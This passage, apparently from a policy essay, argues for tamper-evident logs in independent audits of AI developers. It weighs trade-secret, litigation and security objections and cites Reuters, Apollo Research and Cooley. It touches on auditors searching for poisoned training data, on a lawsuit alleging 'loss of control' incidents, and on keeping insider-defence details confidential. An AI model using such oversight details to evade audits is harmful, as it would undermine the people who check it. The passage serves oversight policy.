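Developers worry most about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports but does redact confidential information. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

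A log avoids this conflict for much of an audit. An auditor could publish the root, the seed and a sentence such as "of 40 selected entries, 38 matched their files and the developer did not open two". This reveals nothing about the files, and the developer can't make the result look better by redacting it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that outsiders try to verify or disprove. An auditor could test a claim such as "two people approved every environment in this run" without opening any of the environments.

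Log entries reveal the pace of a company's work, and an auditor looking for poisoned data has to see the training material itself. The developer can require confidentiality and supervise the visit. Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Such rules protect secrets, but they also slow the work and may discourage employees from speaking openly.

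The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review which parts of an audit legal privilege might protect. Litigation is a real risk. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", in the same week the company announced its assessors. The Illinois law exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, but a court could still order a company to produce one.

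A log makes it harder for a company to get rid of an embarrassing record, which benefits the public. It also helps an honest company, because witnessed checkpoints from before an incident can disprove a plaintiff's claim that the company altered its training records afterward. Cooley notes that audits can also reveal weaknesses before they lead to enforcement or litigation.

The last objection is that openness would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues warn that descriptions of a company's defences against insiders could guide a malicious employee. They recommend putting these details in a confidential annex for regulators instead of the public report. A log can be divided the same way. The public can have the checkpoints, while only the auditor sees which keys approve environments, since an intelligence service could use that list to decide whom to bribe. The rule for drawing samples can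 also be public, because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone predict the Bitcoin block.
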